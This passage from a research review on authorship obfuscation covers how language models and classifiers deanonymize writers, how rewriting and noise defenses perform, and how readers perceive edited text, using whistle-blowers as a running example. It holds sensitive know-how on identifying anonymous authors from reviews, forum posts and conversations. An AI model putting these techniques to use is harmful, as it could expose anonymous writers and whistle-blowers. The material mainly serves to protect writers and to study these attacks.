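where Pr(y | x) is the probability that the rewriting tool turns x into y, and Pr(x) is the probability that the writer used x in the first place. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) applies this rule to test a language-model rewriter against an attacker who knows the algorithm. The test follows *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024), in which Tong and colleagues also derived a stronger attack that takes the surrounding words into account.

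Suppose a program exchanges every word in a 100-word text for a fixed partner, so that "large" always becomes "big" and "big" always becomes "large". All 100 words change, but an attacker with the list of pairs can recover every one. A second program finds ten places where either of two synonyms would fit and chooses between them by coin toss. Only about five words change, but each synonym is equally likely to be published whichever one the writer used, so the published word gives no clue to the original. If the writer was equally likely to have used either synonym in each place, the attacker has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

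However, the second program left 90 words unchanged, and these may be enough to identify the writer. Random changes protect the writing habits they affect, and a larger rewrite can affect more of them. This is a better argument for large changes than the idea that they are hard to undo.

A fixed rule can also be irreversible if it discards information. If a program turns both "large" and "big" into "big", nobody can tell which one the writer used. But a rule that discards the original wording can still reveal the writer's habits. DS-PAN, as Mahmood and colleagues describe it, counts the contractions in a document. If they outnumber the full forms, it expands them all, and otherwise it contracts all the full forms. An attacker who knows this rule and finds no contractions in a published text can infer that they outnumbered the full forms in the draft.

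Wang's claim is therefore right if "complex" means that many different originals could have led to the same published text. It is wrong for fixed, one-to-one substitutions, however many words they alter. A language model's paraphrase usually fits the first case, since a model can give the same paraphrase for many differently worded sentences. *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) describes an attempt to undo such paraphrases with a model trained on pairs of originals and paraphrases. According to the paper, considerable uncertainty about the original may remain, however good the model is. The method generates several possible originals and keeps the one whose style is furthest from the paraphrase. This is a sensible way to get away from the paraphraser's style, but the text it keeps may still not match the writer's style.

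### Restoring replaced words with a language model

Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, tested whether language models can restore texts in which privacy tools have replaced words at random. One of these tools adds random noise to each word's vector and substitutes the word nearest to the result. More noise produces a larger change. The attacker runs three texts similar to the target through the same tool and shows a language model each original with its altered version. The model then has to restore the target.

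The table shows the results for Yelp reviews by ten authors, with GPT-4o mini as the language model. On unaltered reviews, the classifier identified the correct author 95% of the time. Each cell gives this percentage before and after the attempt at restoration.

| Noise | Similarity to the original | Accuracy, trained on originals | Accuracy, trained on texts altered in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
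| Low | 0.71 → 0.76 | 55.9% → 52.5% | 84.0% → 76.5% |
| Medium | 0.45 → 0.53 | 34.1% → 32.1% | 76.0% → 50.6% |
| High | 0.17 → 0.24 | 20.2% → 11.3% | 73.5% → 25.6% |

The model recovered some of the meaning at every noise level, but never enough to offset a one-step increase in noise. One original email in the study mentions Karen, a weekend in Bolinas and a plan for "just" the four friends. After low noise, the restored version kept Karen and Bolinas but added a made-up trip to the mountains on the eleventh. After high noise, the model produced a passage about Collingwood fans. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4o mini, so a current one might well recover more. But the models in the study may have had an unfair advantage, because public collections such as these could have been in their training data.

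With high noise the reviews were practically nonsense, yet a classifier trained on similar text identified the author 73.5% of the time. It presumably used clues such as length and punctuation. Replacing words one for one leaves the length of a text unchanged, and most of the punctuation survives in the examples that Meisenbacher and colleagues print. When GPT-4o mini tried to restore the reviews, it removed many of these clues, which would explain why accuracy fell to 25.6%. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend that people who use these tools run the restoration themselves before publishing.

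Restoration did help an attacker whose classifier was trained on original text. On emails by 28 employees of the energy company Enron, this classifier was right 38% of the time before any alteration and 14.7% of the time after low noise. Restoring the noisy emails with GPT-4o mini raised this to 29.5%, but an attacker who skipped the restoration and trained on noisy emails got 33.3%. At least for this tool, retraining was the better attack at all three noise levels, whichever of the study's four language models did the restoring.

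These tests also compare perturbation sizes, because the tool and the authors stay the same while the noise changes. On the Yelp reviews, raising the noise from low to high lowered the ordinary attacker's accuracy by about 36 points but the retrained attacker's by only about 10. A writer who tested only against the ordinary attacker would greatly overestimate the benefit of the larger change.

The comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of randomness, since this tool makes larger changes by being more random. It is also of little use for judging rewrites that people could publish, because the meaning disappears as the noise grows. A more informative test would paraphrase different shares of the same documents, as suggested in the previous section, and retrain the attacker each time. It would also be useful to compare a fixed rule with a random one that changes the same number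 of words, but none of these studies ran either test.

### Detecting that a text was altered

An attacker who can tell that someone has altered a text knows to use a retrained classifier. In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood and colleagues tested how easily an attacker can detect alterations made by Mutant-X, DS-PAN and a third tool that moves a text's style towards the average of a collection. They expected automatic edits to make a text less smooth. They measured smoothness by using the language models BERT and GPT-2 to compute how probable each word was in its context, then trained classifiers to distinguish altered documents from originals by the pattern of these probabilities.

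Mahmood and colleagues tried 160 versions of the detector on academic writing from the Brennan-Greenstadt corpus and on blog posts. Between 85% and 90% of the documents were originals. The best versions reached an average F1 score of 0.87 out of 1. The best detector for academic writing found 27 of the 30 altered documents that had fooled an authorship classifier, and raised no false alarms on 235 originals. The best detector for blog posts found about 94 of 113 such posts, and raised about 20 false alarms on 1,000 originals. The researchers picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the results, because they assumed a determined attacker would also try many. A detector chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

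False alarms matter more when alterations are rare. At the rates for blog posts, a company that screened 100,000 posts, including 100 altered ones, would catch about 83 of them and raise roughly 2,000 false alarms. False alarms matter less when the company is investigating a single leaked document. A false alarm also does the attacker little harm. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, a classifier trained on the output of both tools was still right about 68% of the time on unaltered posts.

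The best detectors did slightly better on documents that had fooled the authorship classifier than on altered documents in general. Mahmood and colleagues had predicted this, because they thought successful edits would usually be rougher. The tools differed much more. On average, the detectors missed 72% of Mutant-X's documents, 48% of the style-averaging tool's and only 7% of DS-PAN's. So DS-PAN, whose protection had survived retraining better, was by far the easiest to detect. (The two studies used different versions of Mutant-X and different authors, so the contrast is only approximate.)

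Larger changes are not always easier to detect, because the detectors respond to improbable words, and a clumsy synonym can be less probable than a new sentence. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the noisiest Yelp reviews for Meisenbacher and colleagues, the perplexity of the text fell from 1,964 to 276, even though the result was still far from the original in meaning. A fluent paraphrase of a whole document might therefore escape a detector that catches a few awkward substitutions. A program that recognises machine-written text could still flag the paraphrase, but the attacker would learn only that the writer had used a language model, perhaps just to correct the grammar.

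## What identifies a writer after the style has changed

A rewrite that replaces every stylistic habit still has to keep the message, and with it the topic, the writer's expertise and opinions, and any references to other people's work. These can all help to identify the writer. Language models can use them without samples of anyone's writing, because their training data contains a lot of information about who works on what and who holds which views.

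### Naming the author of a single text

The best evidence on what a rewrite leaves behind comes from the single-text tests by Desai and colleagues, in which the models had no tools or web access. Given 15,136 reviews written for the ICML 2020 conference, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, and Gemini 4 Argon for 38%. The conference never published the reviews or who wrote each one, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

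The models also had to explain their choices. Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of a signed review for the journal *Nature Sustainability* after the signature was removed, and it cited three clues. The reviewer claimed to be "primarily a wellbeing researcher", took a specialist's view of the Easterlin paradox (the puzzle that countries don't seem to become happier in the long run as they become richer), and combined British spelling with slightly non-native grammar. The model explained that the view on the paradox left only a few specialists, and that the spelling and phrasing ruled out most of those. A paraphrase would remove the third clue but not the other two.

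A model's explanation may not reflect how it chose a name. Still, across 5,000 of the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation cited technical reasoning or earlier research, and less often when it cited the review's format.

### What a paraphrase removes

Desai and colleagues tested paraphrase as a defence by asking Argon to make the author's style less identifiable while preserving the content and meaning. Argon rewrote each text twice, then Opus 5.5 and Argon tried to name the author. The table shows how often they succeeded, averaged over the two rewrites.

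| Texts | Opus 5.5, before and after | Argon, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six people | 41.2% → 15.6% | 40.7% → 14.9% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% → 10.4% | 10.0% → 6.9% |
| Public reviews | 20.8% → 14.8% | 23.5% → 15.2% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 20.1% → 16.3% | 18.6% → 15.8% |
| Research papers | 34.7% → 31.4% | 31.7% → 25.0% |

Accuracy fell by more than 60% on the private reviews, but by less than 40% on everything else. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell by only about a tenth.

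The private reviews, a separate collection from the ICML reviews, consist of 398 texts by four of the researchers and two students. Two senior people wrote 174 of the 266 ordinary reviews, and before any rewriting Opus 5.5 recognised them far more often than it recognised the other four. The largest drop in the table may therefore mostly show how well a paraphrase hides these two people.

The experiment probably understates what a determined attacker could do. It did not include Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study. The models also received the same prompt for the rewrites as for the originals, with no warning that the style might be misleading. In earlier experiments, retraining a classifier on rewritten texts recovered much of the lost accuracy, and a prompt to ignore style and concentrate on content might have a similar effect here.

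### How much the topic reveals

Desai and colleagues also tested how often an attacker could identify a co-author from the topic alone. For each of 34 recent papers on language technology, they gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract. They asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher who worked on the problem, and told it that they were not asking who had written the paper. It named a co-author for 12% of the papers when given the keywords and 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model named a co-author for 76%.

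The gap between 53% and 76% does not measure style, because a full paper also contains methods, arguments and citations, and the two prompts asked different questions. With only 34 papers, each one changes the result by about three percentage points. But the test shows that an abstract can identify a researcher even if somebody else has rewritten every sentence.

Reviews gave a very different result. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 28% of the time from the review itself, but only 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review. Paraphrase may have protected reviewers better than authors because researchers choose the topics of their own papers, whereas an editor usually chooses the papers that a reviewer reads.

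A reviewer's own research can still identify them. Of 1,559 public reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 80% of these, compared with 17% of the rest. A reviewer can easily delete such a citation, but a researcher's choice of problem and approach to it are harder to remove. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave language models titles and abstracts and asked them to choose among five experts in the field. The models could still pick out likely authors without clues from style or citations.

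### Writers whom the model already knows

A model can identify a writer only if it already has some information about them. Desai and colleagues measured this by giving a model only a person's name or username and asking it to rate its familiarity with them from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but it identified the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3.

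A model's familiarity with a writer also limits how well a paraphrase can hide them. For 34 of the stories, Opus 5.5 rated the author as very familiar. It correctly named the author for 32 of these stories before the rewriting and for an average of 27.5 afterwards. Writers like these can't undo that familiarity by deleting old posts, because deletion doesn't affect models that have already learned from those posts.

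A writer can ask a model the same question about their own name. A high rating is a clear warning, but a writer with a low rating can still be identified. More than half of Argon's correct answers on Reddit (70 of 126) were for accounts it had rated below 1.5. More reasoning can also make up for limited familiarity. On 19 Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 44% at the highest.

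An attacker may also have a list of suspects. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the public list of 3,672 ICML reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%, although about 16% of those reviews were by people not on the list.

An employee who has published nothing under their own name is much safer from this kind of attack, but their employer may still be able to identify them from what the text describes. If a leaked memo describes a meeting, the employer can check who was there.

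### Rewriting the clues that the attacker found

Desai and colleagues gave Argon the same general instruction for every text. A more specific instruction might protect better, and Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested this on news articles in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*. Their attacker was an agent, a language model (GPT-4.1) that can use other software. It measured features such as average sentence length, punctuation and the share of words that occur only once, and added a short description of the style. It then used these results to estimate how likely it was that two sets of writing had the same author.

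After each attack, the agent listed the features that had identified the author and turned them into instructions for a rewrite. If technical vocabulary had been decisive, for example, the instructions might ask for more varied wording. Zhang and Zhang compared these guided rewrites with plain paraphrases in two tests. In the first, the agent compared an article with up to 500 earlier articles by a particular journalist and decided whether that journalist had written it. Half of the test articles were by the journalist, so guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.5. In the second, the agent had to find the author in a large database.

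| Version | Recognising one journalist (F1) | True author among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewrite | 0.561 | 1.2% |

The plain paraphrase did little against an attacker who already suspected the right person, while the guided rewrite reduced the agent's performance to not much better than chance. However, the agent that judged the rewrites had also supplied the instructions for them. Mutant-X performed similarly well against the classifier that had guided it, but much less well against others. Zhang and Zhang did not try a different attacker or show the agent rewritten articles by the same journalists.

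They also report that the meaning stayed largely the same, but give no similarity scores. The instructions could include changing the themes an article emphasised, so some of the extra protection may have come from changed content. The agent relied mainly on measures of style, which a rewrite can alter, so the experiment doesn't show that guided rewriting would work against a model that recognises the author's expertise.

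### Matching facts instead of sentences

Some attacks hardly use the writer's sentences. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried to match 987 people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts among about 89,000 active ones on Hacker News, a technology forum. A language model summarised each account's posts as a short biography and each LinkedIn profile as a list of jobs and education. The researchers converted these summaries into vectors and selected the 100 accounts closest to each profile. A second model selected the most likely account or selected none, and a third checked the choice and gave a confidence score.

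When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the proposed matches were correct, the program found 45.1% of the true matches. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%. Most of the gain came from the models that compared the candidates, since the vectors alone found 4.4%.

A language model wrote the biographies, so little of the users' own style can have reached the later steps. Paraphrasing the forum posts first would presumably have barely changed the biographies, although Lermen and colleagues didn't test this. The researchers removed direct identifiers, including links between each person's two profiles, but the people in the experiment had originally posted those links openly, so they may have revealed more about themselves than someone trying to stay anonymous would.

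People can be identified even without prose. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) revisits a well-known attack on anonymised film ratings from Netflix. In the version with the least information about each person, language-model agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching program.

Details that look harmless separately can identify a writer when combined. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' posts in a general film forum with their posts in smaller ones. They identified 3.1% of the users who had mentioned a single film in both places, and 48.1% of those with ten or more films in common. In both cases, 90% of the proposed matches were correct.

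A simple calculation shows why. If N people could have written a text and each detail is true of a fraction p of them, the number who fit all the details is roughly

N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ …,

as long as the details are independent. In a company of 2,000 people, one detail that fits a tenth of the staff leaves 200 suspects, two leave 20, and three leave only 2. Rewording the details changes none of these numbers. If the writer makes one of the three vague enough to fit half of the staff, 10 suspects remain.

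### Many texts by one person

Each new post under the same pseudonym can add a detail to this product and gives the attacker another sample of the style. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with unaltered Reddit comments. The true author was among the attacker's top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16.

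Most rewriting methods treat each text separately, so the rewrites may all share the same remaining habits. Ma and colleagues instead choose the rewrites together. Their program first produces an abstract of each post, and a language model writes several new versions from the abstract. The program discards the half that are closest in style to the original. It then divides the person's posts into two groups and chooses versions that minimise

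α × (similarity to the person's other group) − (1 − α) × (similarity to other people's groups),

where α sets the balance between the two aims. A low value means that the two groups don't look like one person's work and that each resembles the work of other users.

In the tests, the attacker had to match two groups of rewritten posts by the same person, among 250 users. Ma and colleagues scored the attacker by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, then multiplying by 100. A perfect attacker scores 100, and random ranking gives about 2.4. With one Reddit post in each group, the attacker scored 2.2, no better than chance. With 16 posts in each group, the score rose to 39.8, even against the better of the program's two versions. The attacker scored 54.7 against JAMDEC, which rewrites each text separately, and 92.7 against KiP, a language model trained to hide style.

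Choosing the versions together therefore helps, but a rewrite that hides its author when published alone can still help an attacker identify them later. The comparison somewhat favours the new program, because it chose its versions with the same kind of neural network that the attacker used. But it also did better than JAMDEC and KiP against an independent attacker that used traditional measures of style. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private topics, events and preferences can survive in the rewrites. Making someone's posts more like other people's also raises the risk that an attacker blames one of those people.

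In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in conversations with AI systems. Some services hide a user's identity from the company that runs the language model but still pass on what the user writes. An attacker with older, identified conversations could link at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for roughly 50 to 75% of a small group of programmers. The attacker also wrongly matched up to 10% of the people with no earlier conversations on file to somebody else.

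Rewriting the programmers' messages with StyleRemix made little difference, as did using a tool that removed names and stylistic quirks. The attacker compared vectors that represent meaning, and programmers probably return to the same projects. The measure is also demanding, since one successful link counts as identification however well the other conversations are disguised. Pham and colleagues conclude that better defences will have to change the meaning that the attacker's software detects.

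### Removing or generalising the content

For further protection, the writer has to delete identifying details or make them less specific. Deleting names is seldom enough, because a job, a place and a date can together identify someone. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) points out that such details often carry the information readers need. It proposes a system that first looks for passages that could help an agent with web search identify the person, then rewrites them while trying to keep the text useful.

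*AgentDoxx* (2026) describes another system that repeatedly revises a text in response to a simulated attacker, and one called IncogniText that steers the attacker towards false personal details. False details could protect a forum user but would be a poor choice for a whistle-blower whose report has to be accurate. *AgentDoxx* also notes that earlier evaluations of these defences used attackers without web search, so they don't show how well the defences work against an agent that can look up the details left in the text.

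Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off on a small scale when they replaced usernames, email addresses and similar identifiers with placeholders. This made people harder to identify but lowered the score for preserving meaning. They used this step for tweets and news articles, but not for Reddit or blog posts, where it could have removed useful content.

Suppose a hospital employee writes: "As the only statistician on the Leeds trial, I told Dr Shaw in March that 11 of the 40 patients were missing from the results." Any paraphrase that keeps all of these details will still identify the writer to Dr Shaw. A very general version might be "A member of staff warned a manager that a clinical trial had left out some patients." Hundreds of people could have written that, but a regulator reading it would not know which trial to investigate or that the warning came from someone who understood the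 data.

A better compromise is "In the Leeds trial, 11 of the 40 patients are missing from the results." This version drops the writer's job, the conversation and the month but keeps the claim about missing patients, which the regulator can check. Anyone with access to the results could now be the source, although if only two people had access, the writer is still one of two suspects. The reader also loses the evidence that a manager knew about the problem, which may have been the most serious part of the complaint.

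## The price in readability, meaning and computation

A rewrite that hides its author can still fail if readers misunderstand it or don't believe it. When a program chooses the edits, minimal perturbation reduces this risk and saves computation, but less than expected.

### Safe, sound and sensible

PAN, a series of competitions on the forensic analysis of text, included a task on authorship obfuscation from 2016 to 2018. *Author Obfuscation* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2016) presented the first round as an attack on the best authorship verifiers of the time. The organisers judged obfuscation programs by three properties. A program is safe if forensic analysis of its texts doesn't reveal the original author, sound if its texts follow from the originals, and sensible if its texts are inconspicuous. Verification software measured safety, and people judged the other two.

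A program can easily have two of these properties without the third. One that returns the draft unchanged is sound and sensible but not safe, and one that returns a well-written but unrelated article is safe and sensible but not sound. Seven teams took part over the three years. Some of their programs changed too little to mislead most of the verifiers, while others misled several but produced text that was hard to read.

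Kocher and Savoy entered a cautious program that raised or lowered the frequency of selected features, depending on the author's habits in other documents. It made few changes and used only rules that were very likely to produce correct English. This helps preserve the text, since any edit can introduce an error. But the number of such reliable rules is limited, and an attacker can learn them, as Zhai and colleagues did with DS-PAN.

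Soundness, defined this way, rules out false details but allows a program to leave things out. For example, "A clinical trial left out some patients" passes because it follows from the hospital employee's sentence about the Leeds trial. The writer therefore also needs to list the facts that readers must learn and look for each one in the rewrite.

To measure safety, Wang recommends a ranking score based on testing every program against the same 44 verifiers from earlier PAN competitions. The score adjusts for the difficulty of each text and the biases of each verifier, which makes programs easier to compare. It does not measure readability, however, so a program that produced gibberish could rank first.

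### What a formal guarantee costs

Some programs add noise to a text to obtain differential privacy. As Wang explains it, this guarantee requires a randomised program M to satisfy

Pr[M(x₁) = z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x₂) = z]

for every output z and every pair of neighbouring inputs x₁ and x₂. The definition comes from work on tables of personal records, where two tables are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A single anonymous post is like a table with one record, so any two documents count as neighbours. The number ε is the privacy loss budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

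Suppose a regulator knows that the writer sent a complaint about either missing patients or canteen prices, and considers the two equally likely. If ε is 0.5, the published text can make the regulator at most 62% sure which complaint it was, because e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5) is about 0.62. The guarantee covers everything in the document, so it hides the message as well as the style. If ε is 5, the regulator can be up to 99% sure, but so can an attacker choosing between two suspects. These limits describe the worst case, and in practice a program may change the style more than the content.

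Programs that add noise to one word at a time use up the privacy budget quickly because the losses add up. With an ε of 0.5 per word, a 100-word text has a total of 50, and since e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, the guarantee then rules out almost nothing. Keeping the total at 0.5 would leave only 0.005 per word, and each replacement would be nearly independent of the original word. Khan and colleagues and Meisenbacher and colleagues both got near-nonsense from their noisiest settings, as one would expect. A paraphrase offers no such guarantee, but readers can understand it.

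### How often readers notice small edits

Replacing a few words avoids these extremes, and many researchers have assumed that readers won't notice. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this with 378 people. They used nine word-replacement programs to alter film and service reviews until a classifier misjudged whether each review was positive or negative. Each participant read five altered reviews mixed with five unrelated originals. For each review, they judged whether a computer had altered it, labelled its sentiment and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. The table gives the results for five of the programs, and for all nine together.

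| Version | Suspected of alteration | Sentiment labelled correctly | Clarity (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 21.4% | 88.8% | 3.44 |
| FGA | 46.5% | 84.2% | 3.06 |
| BAE | 50.6% | 55.4% | 2.64 |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% | 2.72 |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 74.8% | 2.26 |
| PSO | 68.5% | 63.5% | 2.34 |
| All nine programs | 60.3% | 71.9% | 2.60 |

Participants suspected most of the altered reviews, and when told how many words had changed, they picked out 52% of the changed words. People with professional proficiency in English were more suspicious than either native speakers or people with limited English. BAE shows why PAN judged soundness and sensibleness separately, since a word can fit its sentence and still reverse the meaning. It uses BERT to choose words that fit the context, so its reviews aroused less suspicion than most, but readers labelled their sentiment correctly only slightly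 more often than by guessing.

Readers also became more suspicious and found the meaning less clear as the share of altered words rose, though they were no worse at labelling the sentiment. This supports making few edits when the edits are automatic word replacements. It does not show whether a fluent paraphrase of the whole text would arouse more suspicion than a handful of bad synonyms.

Dyrmishi's figures probably exaggerate the problem for anonymous writers. A program that misleads a sentiment classifier targets the words that express the opinion, whereas one that hides an author can change "on" to "upon". Dyrmishi and colleagues also spread their sample evenly over perturbation sizes, up to 40% of the words, so heavily altered reviews may have been overrepresented. The participants knew that a program might have replaced some words, which an ordinary reader wouldn't be looking for. However,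 no review was longer than 50 words, and readers have more chances to notice something odd in a longer document.

The study reports that readers who saw grammar errors in an altered review were less likely to suspect it (44.6%) than readers who saw none (73.0%). This is hard to believe, and the answers may have been swapped in the analysis. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. The results for individual programs also suggest a swap. BERTAttack's reviews supposedly contained errors least often, yet readers who could see the originals reported added errors in its reviews more often than in any other program's. CLARE ranked at the opposite end on both measures. A writer shouldn't conclude from this study that bad grammar makes a text look natural.

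### Degrees of suspicion

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras asked people to rate single film reviews from 1 (certainly written by a human and unaltered) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). These ratings show how sure readers are, which answers to a yes-or-no question would not. Three of the four programs used to alter the reviews replaced words, and the fourth, called Pruthi after one of its inventors, introduced typing errors.

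| Version | Mean suspicion (1–5) | Rated 4 or 5 | Mean BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 | 17% | – |
| Alzantot | 2.23 | 21% | 0.75 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 0.83 |
| Pruthi (typing errors) | 2.55 | 30% | 0.87 |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 0.84 |

Across all four programs, readers rated 27% of the altered reviews as probably or certainly altered, far below Dyrmishi's 60.3%. Tonni and colleagues point out that the share rises to 71%, closer to Dyrmishi's, if any rating above 1 counts as suspicion. But that rule also counts 61% of the original reviews as suspicious. The gap between altered and original reviews is about 10 percentage points on either count, compared with 39 in Dyrmishi's study, so the two studies still differ on how noticeable such edits are. Dyrmishi's larger perturbations may partly explain this.

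Alzantot kept the least original wording of the four methods, as measured by BLEU, but its reviews looked the least suspicious. Readers could barely tell them from untouched ones. BAE and the typing errors changed less of the wording but looked more suspicious. A writer can therefore make a text less suspicious by choosing better replacements, even if that means making more of them.

Measures of overlap are little help in choosing a rewrite. For individual reviews, the correlation between METEOR and suspicion was only −0.06, and none of the other ten measures correlated much more strongly. A METEOR score of 0.95 therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will find the text natural. But all four programs averaged scores above 0.9, so the test doesn't show whether a score of 0.3 would be just as harmless.

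Tonni and colleagues then trained a program to predict suspicion and had TextFooler reject any version with a predicted score above 2.5. TextFooler found a less suspicious version for 42 of the 61 reviews that had exceeded this limit, but none for the other 19. Every extra condition on readability removes some of the edits that would have misled the classifier. The researchers tested 23 of the 42 on new readers, who preferred the less suspicious version in 18 cases, an encouraging improvement for such a small test.

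How much suspicion matters depends on the readers. Someone evading an automatic filter may not care whether people notice the changes, as long as they understand the text. A whistle-blower needs to be believed, and a regulator may take a report less seriously if they suspect that a program wrote or altered it.

### Edits that look odd

*Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) used TextFooler to alter reviews from Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies. The target was a classifier that predicted the reviewer's gender, a task closer to stylometry than sentiment analysis is. The edits reduced the classifier's accuracy from 82% to 9%. Readers then compared 1,800 altered reviews with their originals and rated the difference from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different), with an average of 2.82.

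The researchers singled out three kinds of edit: altered names, such as "porcelain" for "China" in a review of imported cables; wrong grammatical forms, such as "technician" for "technical"; and foreign words, such as the French "lois" (laws) for "bill". Wrong forms were the most common, appearing in 598 reviews, while altered names appeared in 100 and foreign words in 22. Only altered names had a statistically significant effect on the ratings, and reviews containing them averaged 3.12. The three kinds together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, so avoiding them removes some embarrassing mistakes but leaves most of what readers dislike.

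For an anonymous writer, a changed name is usually worse than awkward wording. If "Leeds" becomes "Bradford", an accusation against a hospital still reads naturally but names the wrong one. Mutant-X's rule against replacing proper nouns is therefore sensible, and a writer could extend it to numbers, dates and technical terms. These details can also identify the writer, but the writer, rather than a program that substitutes synonyms, should decide which ones to remove.

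Tonni and colleagues added rules against all three kinds of edit and applied them to the 449 reviews that readers had rated 4 or 5. Ratings improved for 247 of them, and the average for the whole collection fell from 2.82 to 2.54 (lower is better). The true benefit is probably smaller, because the new average uses the revised version only where it scored better and keeps the old version everywhere else. Most reviews also had only one rating, and some of the worst ratings would have improved if another person had rated the same text.

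The altered reviews were also harder to read. Their average Flesch Reading Ease score, where higher means easier, fell from 50.9 to 46.8. The formula lowers the score for longer sentences and for words with more syllables. Replacing words one for one doesn't change sentence length, so nearly all of the drop must have come from added syllables. At 84.6 points for each extra syllable per word, the drop amounts to about five extra syllables per 100 words.

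A larger rewrite can raise the readability score. If a writer splits long sentences so that the average falls from 25 words to 15, the text gains about 10 points, more than twice what it lost to the synonyms. The participants who "dumbed down" their writing for Brennan and colleagues did something similar. The formula doesn't measure meaning, and choppy prose would score well, but a strong perturbation doesn't have to be hard to read.

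### Are small edits cheaper to compute?

Finding a small change can take a lot of computation. In most rounds, Mutant-X creates 25 new texts for the classifier to score. With 100 runs of up to 25 rounds each, disguising one document could take 62,500 queries, not counting the texts from crossover. Runs that succeed early need fewer.

TextFooler searches more directly, ranking the words by their effect on the classifier's prediction, then trying synonyms for the highest-ranked words until the prediction changes. For a 500-word post, it might rank the words by removing each in turn, then try ten synonyms for every word it replaces.

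| Words replaced | Queries to rank the words | Queries to test synonyms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 250 | 750 |
| 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Continuing past the first error to replace four times as many words only doubles the number of queries, because the ranking takes the same number of queries in both cases.

Neither program finds the smallest possible change. In practice, a "minimal" perturbation of a text is a small one that the search happened to find. To be sure that no set of five replacements would work in a 500-word text with ten synonyms for each word, a program would have to test about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ texts.

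A language model can paraphrase the post without querying a classifier. At an assumed 20 words per second, a small model on a personal computer would take 25 seconds. Mutant-X's 62,500 queries take about a minute if a simple classifier answers each one in a thousandth of a second, or 52 minutes if a neural classifier needs a twentieth of a second. The direct search would finish in under 40 seconds even with 750 queries to the slower classifier. Small edits may therefore still take less computation when the search is simple, but the difference is too small to matter when choosing how to disguise an important document. Ranking revealing phrases in advance, as ALISON does, can also avoid much of the search.

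Testing the result against an adaptive attacker takes far more computation, because the writer has to rewrite every candidate's known writing too. In Wang's example, the 17 suspects' writing totals about 110,000 words, or about 220 passages of 500 words. The language model in the previous calculation would need about an hour and a half. Mutant-X could need nearly 14 million queries, which would take about four hours with the fast classifier and eight days with the slow one. The attacker has to do the same work, so a slow method may deter someone with only a casual interest, but it is unlikely to deter a company trying to win a lawsuit.

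Small edits save the most time when the writer checks the text by hand. After a complete paraphrase, the writer has to compare every sentence with the draft and look for claims that have become stronger, weaker or vaguer. This might take an hour for a two-page memo, which is worth it if the writer's job is at risk, but someone who posts every day will probably not keep it up.

### Choosing between versions

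Suppose a writer has made three versions of a report and tested the method used for each on similar documents. The figures below are invented. Each risk is the share of documents whose author the attacker correctly named, and the meaning score is the share of important facts that an independent reader could recover.

| Version | Risk: classifier that guided the edits | Risk: retrained classifier | Risk: language model | Worst risk | Meaning |
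|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few word replacements | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase, corrected by hand | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Heavy paraphrase, uncorrected | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

A writer who tested only against the first classifier would prefer the word replacements to the corrected paraphrase, since they seem safer and keep more of the meaning. The worst risk is a better guide because the writer can't choose the attacker. If the writer requires a risk of at most 0.25 and a meaning score of at least 0.80, only the corrected paraphrase passes. The word replacements are too risky, and the heavy paraphrase loses nearly half the facts.

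These limits are a matter of judgement, and it is worth checking how much the choice depends on them. One way is to give each version the score

meaning − λ × worst risk,

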